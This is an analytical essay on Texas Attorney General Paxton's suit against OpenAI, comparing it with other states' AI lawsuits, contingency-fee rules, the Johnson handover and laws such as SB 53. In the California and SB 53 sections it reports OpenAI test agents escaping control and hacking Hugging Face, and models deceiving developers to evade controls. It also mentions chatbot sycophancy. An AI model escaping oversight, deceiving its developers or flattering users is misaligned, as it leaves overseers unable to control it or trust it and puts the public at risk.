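Neither defense is very convincing. Sending a civil investigative demand requires far less than proving a violation, and Paxton could have used the DTPA to ask whether Musk's company had misled users about Grok's safeguards. He announced his investigations of Character.AI, DeepSeek and Meta, so it would be odd for him to keep an investigation of Musk's company quiet. In 2025, under a Republican administration, the Federal Trade Commission sent orders about chatbots and children to Musk's company as well as to OpenAI, Meta and others.

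Paxton had also used the DTPA earlier in a way that helped Musk. In November 2023 he began investigating Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had reported that ads on Musk's platform X were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts. A federal judge blocked the investigation, and in May 2025 an appeals court upheld the order, finding that Media Matters was likely to show that Paxton had retaliated against it for its reporting. The investigation began almost three years before Musk's 2026 donations, so Paxton may have favored Musk out of political sympathy rather than for money.

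None of this is a reason to drop the OpenAI case. If Texas has been treating Musk's company too gently, it can investigate Grok as well.

### Private lawyers and their fees

Paxton has often hired outside counsel for his largest technology cases. Klibanoff reports that the state's lawyers in the OpenAI suit include Ashley Keller, whom she calls a "frequent flyer", and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment. Keller's firm also represented Texas against Meta. The Texas Tribune investigated his office's use of private lawyers in July 2025.

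The choice of Buzbee looks particularly bad. The Texas House impeached Paxton partly over allegations that he had used his office to help a donor, and the state Senate acquitted him. Paxton then gave Buzbee, who had defended him, a role in a major state case against a donor's competitor. Buzbee is an experienced trial lawyer and may do the job well, but an attorney general who cared about appearances would have picked someone else.

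Private lawyers do help the state match the large legal teams that companies like OpenAI can afford. The state may not have enough experienced litigators to do that alone while also handling its ordinary work. If the private lawyers agree to be paid only from what they recover, taxpayers don't have to fund the case in advance. This kind of litigation follows the model of the tobacco cases of the 1990s, when attorneys general used consumer protection laws to win large settlements. Texas got $17 billion, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Republicans built the attorney general's office into a conservative machine* (2026), which reprints a Texas Tribune analysis.

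The private firms in that case also did very well, with an award of $3.3 billion. The Texas Government Code now sets limits on contingent fees, which are fees that depend on the outcome. It calculates them as

fee = hours worked × hourly rate × multiplier.

Without the legislature's approval, the multiplier cannot exceed 4 and the fee cannot exceed 35% of the amount recovered. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a firm works 10,000 hours at $900 an hour with the maximum multiplier. The formula gives

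10,000 × $900 × 4 = $36,000,000,

or $3,600 for each hour of work. If the state recovers only $50 million, the cap reduces the fee to

0.35 × $50,000,000 = $17,500,000.

If the company promises to change its conduct and pays nothing, the firm gets nothing.

This is a particular problem in AI cases. The Pieces settlement brought in no money, so a firm working on contingency would have earned nothing from the most useful result Paxton has had against an AI company. If Keller and Buzbee are working on contingency, they have a financial reason to prefer a large payment from OpenAI over better safeguards for teenagers. The attorney general can insist on the safeguards because he has to approve any settlement, but he would have to be willing to overrule the lawyers he hired.

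### The handover to Nathan Johnson

Paxton lost to the Democrat James Talarico on November 3 despite Musk's money. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) calls Talarico's win the first Democratic victory in a statewide Texas election since 1994. Johnson won the race for attorney general the same day, beating the Republican Mayes Middleton by more than five percentage points.

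Since then, Paxton's office has dropped nearly two dozen cases. The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026), a reprint of a December 1 Texas Tribune interview, mentions suits against the Council on American-Islamic Relations, the Latino voting rights group Jolt, a Catholic charity that helps migrants, and out-of-state doctors accused of mailing abortion pills into Texas. Focal News' *Paxton Drops CAIR Terror Designation Suit* (2026) adds the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue and the college sports association NCAA. Tammye's *Paxton drops anti-trans lawsuits against doctors* (2026) likewise calls the dropped cases "culture war" suits. None of the named cases is against an AI company, and the OpenAI suit appears to be still pending.

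Johnson called the dropped cases "bogus" and "political stunts", and argued that Paxton's office would have kept them if they had any merit. By that reasoning, the OpenAI suit looks somewhat better, since Paxton has apparently continued it after it could no longer help his campaign. This is weak evidence, though, because dropping a suit against Musk's competitor a few weeks after filing it would have been embarrassing, and Paxton may want Musk's support again.

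*Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson will review all of Paxton's lawsuits and has signaled he won't continue some of the more controversial ones. It is unclear what he will do about OpenAI. He has said that consumer protection and antitrust enforcement are among his most urgent priorities because Paxton neglected them, and *Texas' new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection* (Asch, 2026) reports that he wants to rebuild the office. A Democrat with those priorities has little reason to drop a case about chatbots and children.

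Paxton has sued many technology companies, so Johnson's charge of neglect may refer to ordinary consumer work, such as pursuing local scams, which gets much less attention than a suit against OpenAI.

Johnson could keep the claims against OpenAI but replace the outside lawyers, or drop the demand for approval of new models and concentrate on what OpenAI told users about safety. He also promised Axios that he would not be "selective in my enforcement", and investigating Grok would be an easy way to start keeping that promise.

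## How other state attorneys general have acted on AI

Texas was the tenth state known to have sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, and California brought a related case three weeks later. Most of these suits rely on the suing state's version of the DTPA, so Paxton's main claim is now common, though some of the orders he wants are much less common.

### The suits against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. He alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the company hid serious risks and suppressed internal warnings while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida had already opened a criminal investigation, after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Texas cites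 the same shooting in its petition but has announced no criminal inquiry.

Florida's legal basis is broader than Texas's. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the state also asks the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers and that its distribution of ChatGPT is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public safety. Florida could win on either claim even if OpenAI never misled anyone. But judges have been wary of applying nuisance law to products. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

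On October 14, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits in their own courts. Their main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and argue that its age rating for its app, 12 or 13 and over, adds to a false appearance of safety. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

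Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The teen version may help OpenAI resist an order for new safeguards, but it does little to answer claims about what the company told parents in earlier years.

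California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI on November 16 over how it tests its models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If he can prove this, California will have the misleading statement it needs for a deception claim about testing. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give his office details of every incident.

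*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

| State and date in 2026 | Main legal grounds | Orders sought, apart from money |
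|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | Deceptive and unfair practices, public nuisance, duty of care | Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe; get parents' consent before using minors' data |
| Eight states, October 14 | Consumer protection, plus privacy law in some states | Add safeguards to ChatGPT; in some suits, restrict self-improving models |
| Texas, October 23 | DTPA and SCOPE Act | Keep minors off ChatGPT; get outside approval for new models |
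| California, November 16 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Stop unsafe development and testing |

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits. Florida sued almost five months before Texas and has no public result either, so the lack of one in the Texas case does not count against Paxton.

The states may be hoping to repeat their success against Meta, which in August 2026 settled claims over teenagers' use of social media. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts the settlement at $16.7 billion. Newsroom America says the same approach won only $942 million from Meta, perhaps because it is counting a different case.

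A larger group of states is still investigating OpenAI. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the company with a subpoena on June 12 on behalf of 42 states. They want records on how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is unclear whether Texas is one of them. A joint investigation is slower than a single state's lawsuit, but the states share one set of evidence and OpenAI has a reason to negotiate with all of them at once.

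### What is unusual about the Texas suit

Florida sued Altman personally before Texas did, and Bot Mutiny reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has done so as well.

Texas's use of private lawyers is also ordinary. The eight states that sued on October 14 share outside counsel, and large parts of their complaints are identical. In Iowa, Chief Deputy Attorney General Blankinship asked for approval to hire the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingent fee for work against OpenAI, and argued that a competitive selection process was not feasible. The contingent fee would give the firm the usual financial reason to put money ahead of safeguards. Texas differs in choosing Buzbee, Paxton's former defense lawyer.

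The proposed ban on minors goes further than Florida's main request about children. Florida wants OpenAI to get parents' consent before collecting a child's data and to let users opt out. That would leave it mostly to parents to decide whether their children use ChatGPT.

Texas's most unusual demand is that an outside evaluator approve new models. EPIC's list of Florida's demands includes nothing similar, and the coverage of California's suit mentions no such evaluator. The closest parallel is in the October 14 suits. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states want limits on building self-improving AI models until those models are shown to be aligned with human values.

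That demand is narrower than Texas's because it covers only models that can improve themselves, but broader because it would apply during development, before there is anything to release. It would also be harder to enforce, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values, and a state judge is unlikely to find one. Texas's proposal would at least have an expert make the decision.

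### Musk's company and Character.AI

California has done more than Texas about Grok. In January 2026, Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into nonconsensual sexual images that users had made with Grok, and on January 16 he sent a cease-and-desist letter to xAI, the Musk company that develops it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) notes that creating or distributing child sexual abuse material is a crime and argues that the company's practices also violate California's civil laws. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open in mid-February. No lawsuit, settlement or penalty appears to have followed.

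That month, according to Taylor and colleagues, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI, demanding that it remove such images, suspend the users responsible, and explain how it would permanently stop Grok from making more. xAI had not publicly responded by late July, so a Texas investigation of Grok might not have achieved much. But Paxton could have used California's legal analysis as a starting point.

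Kentucky moved faster than Texas against Character.AI. Its Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued in January 2026, 13 months after Paxton announced his first investigation of the company. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that Coleman used the state's consumer protection and data privacy acts, the same types of law available to Paxton. According to State AG Report, he is seeking an injunction, penalties and the surrender of profits. He alleges that the company misled parents about the risks and lacked effective age checks and content filters.

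Pennsylvania's case came from Governor Josh Shapiro's administration rather than its attorney general. Fortune (2026) reports that a state investigator opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters, including one presented as a doctor. The law firm Dechert says the case centers on "Emilie", a character created by a user. Emilie allegedly offered to do psychiatric assessments and claimed seven years in practice. The state wants the Commonwealth Court to stop the company from practicing medicine unlawfully.

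Under the law it chose, Pennsylvania does not have to prove that the company made a deceptive promise, but Character.AI can still argue that software cannot practice medicine. Character.AI's answer was due on September 1, and the court appears not to have ruled before the company's bankruptcy in October. Kentucky and Pennsylvania may both end up with claims against a company that has little money and is selling its product. But both states have at least put specific allegations before a judge, and it is unclear whether Texas has.

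### Joint letters and Alabama's subpoena

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote jointly to the major chatbot developers, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for knowingly harming children. It is uncertain whether Texas signed.

In December 2025, the attorneys general sent a second letter to major AI companies about what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They urged the companies to adapt conversations to a child's age and to refer users to mental health professionals or the police when conversations turned to self-harm or threats of violence. They also asked the companies to let outside experts evaluate their systems before release and publish the findings. This resembles Texas's demand for an evaluator, but the experts would have had no power to block a model.

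Texas is not among the 42 states and territories that the Iowa Attorney General listed as signing that letter. California is not on the list either, so a state's absence is weak evidence of how seriously it takes chatbots.

Texas signed the letter telling OpenAI to stop the kind of tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. The Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman on August 3 that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products were safe posed an imminent risk. State AG Report describes all 15 as Republicans. The letter has no legal force, so OpenAI could ignore it without penalty.

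Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later, which does have legal force. Attorney General Steve Marshall demanded all potentially relevant documents and data, and said states must protect consumers while "striking the appropriate balance to foster innovation". Alabama has announced no findings. California investigated the same incident and had filed a lawsuit by mid-November, even though Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

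### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York can also enforce safety regulations against the largest AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as TRAIGA. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

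These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain, when they release a model, how they assessed those risks. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company to the state. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act protects employees who report certain dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

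New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Crowell & Moring reports that the unit James created in November to enforce the act will also give technical help to other investigations in her office. That help would be useful in a deception case, because a lawyer who understands how a company tests its models is more likely to notice a false claim about the tests.

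Neither act requires outside approval before a developer releases a model. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Hochul. Texas is therefore using a general law against deception to ask one judge for a stronger control than either state enacted.

But these laws would not replace the DTPA. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide is far below that threshold. California needs consumer protection and other general laws for such cases just as much as Texas does.

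SB 53 has gaps even in the area it was written for. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 incidents that Bonta describes may fit neither category, so OpenAI may not have had to report them. This could explain why the first page of his complaint names two legal grounds, unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under the act.

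### What the comparison shows about political targeting

Paxton's legal theory has support in both parties. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, a Democrat, made much the same claims as seven Republicans, and Bonta and James are also Democrats. But eight of the complaints came from the same lawyers, so the number of suits overstates how many officials reached this view independently. However many attorneys general agree, the courts will decide whether the theory is right, and they have barely begun to consider it.

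There is also a more innocent explanation for Paxton's timing. He filed nine days after the eight-state action, when suing OpenAI had become an obvious step for an attorney general. Six of those eight states were also electing an attorney general in November, so he was not the only official suing OpenAI in an election season. Bonta waited until after the election.

The comparison is less helpful to Paxton on his choice of targets. Other states' lawsuits against OpenAI show that it was a reasonable target, but they don't explain why Texas left Musk's company, xAI, alone. Bonta pursued both companies, though as a Democrat he had little to lose politically by investigating Musk. The letter that 35 attorneys general sent to xAI is better evidence, because some of the signatories were Republicans who asked about Grok even though Musk prefers their party.
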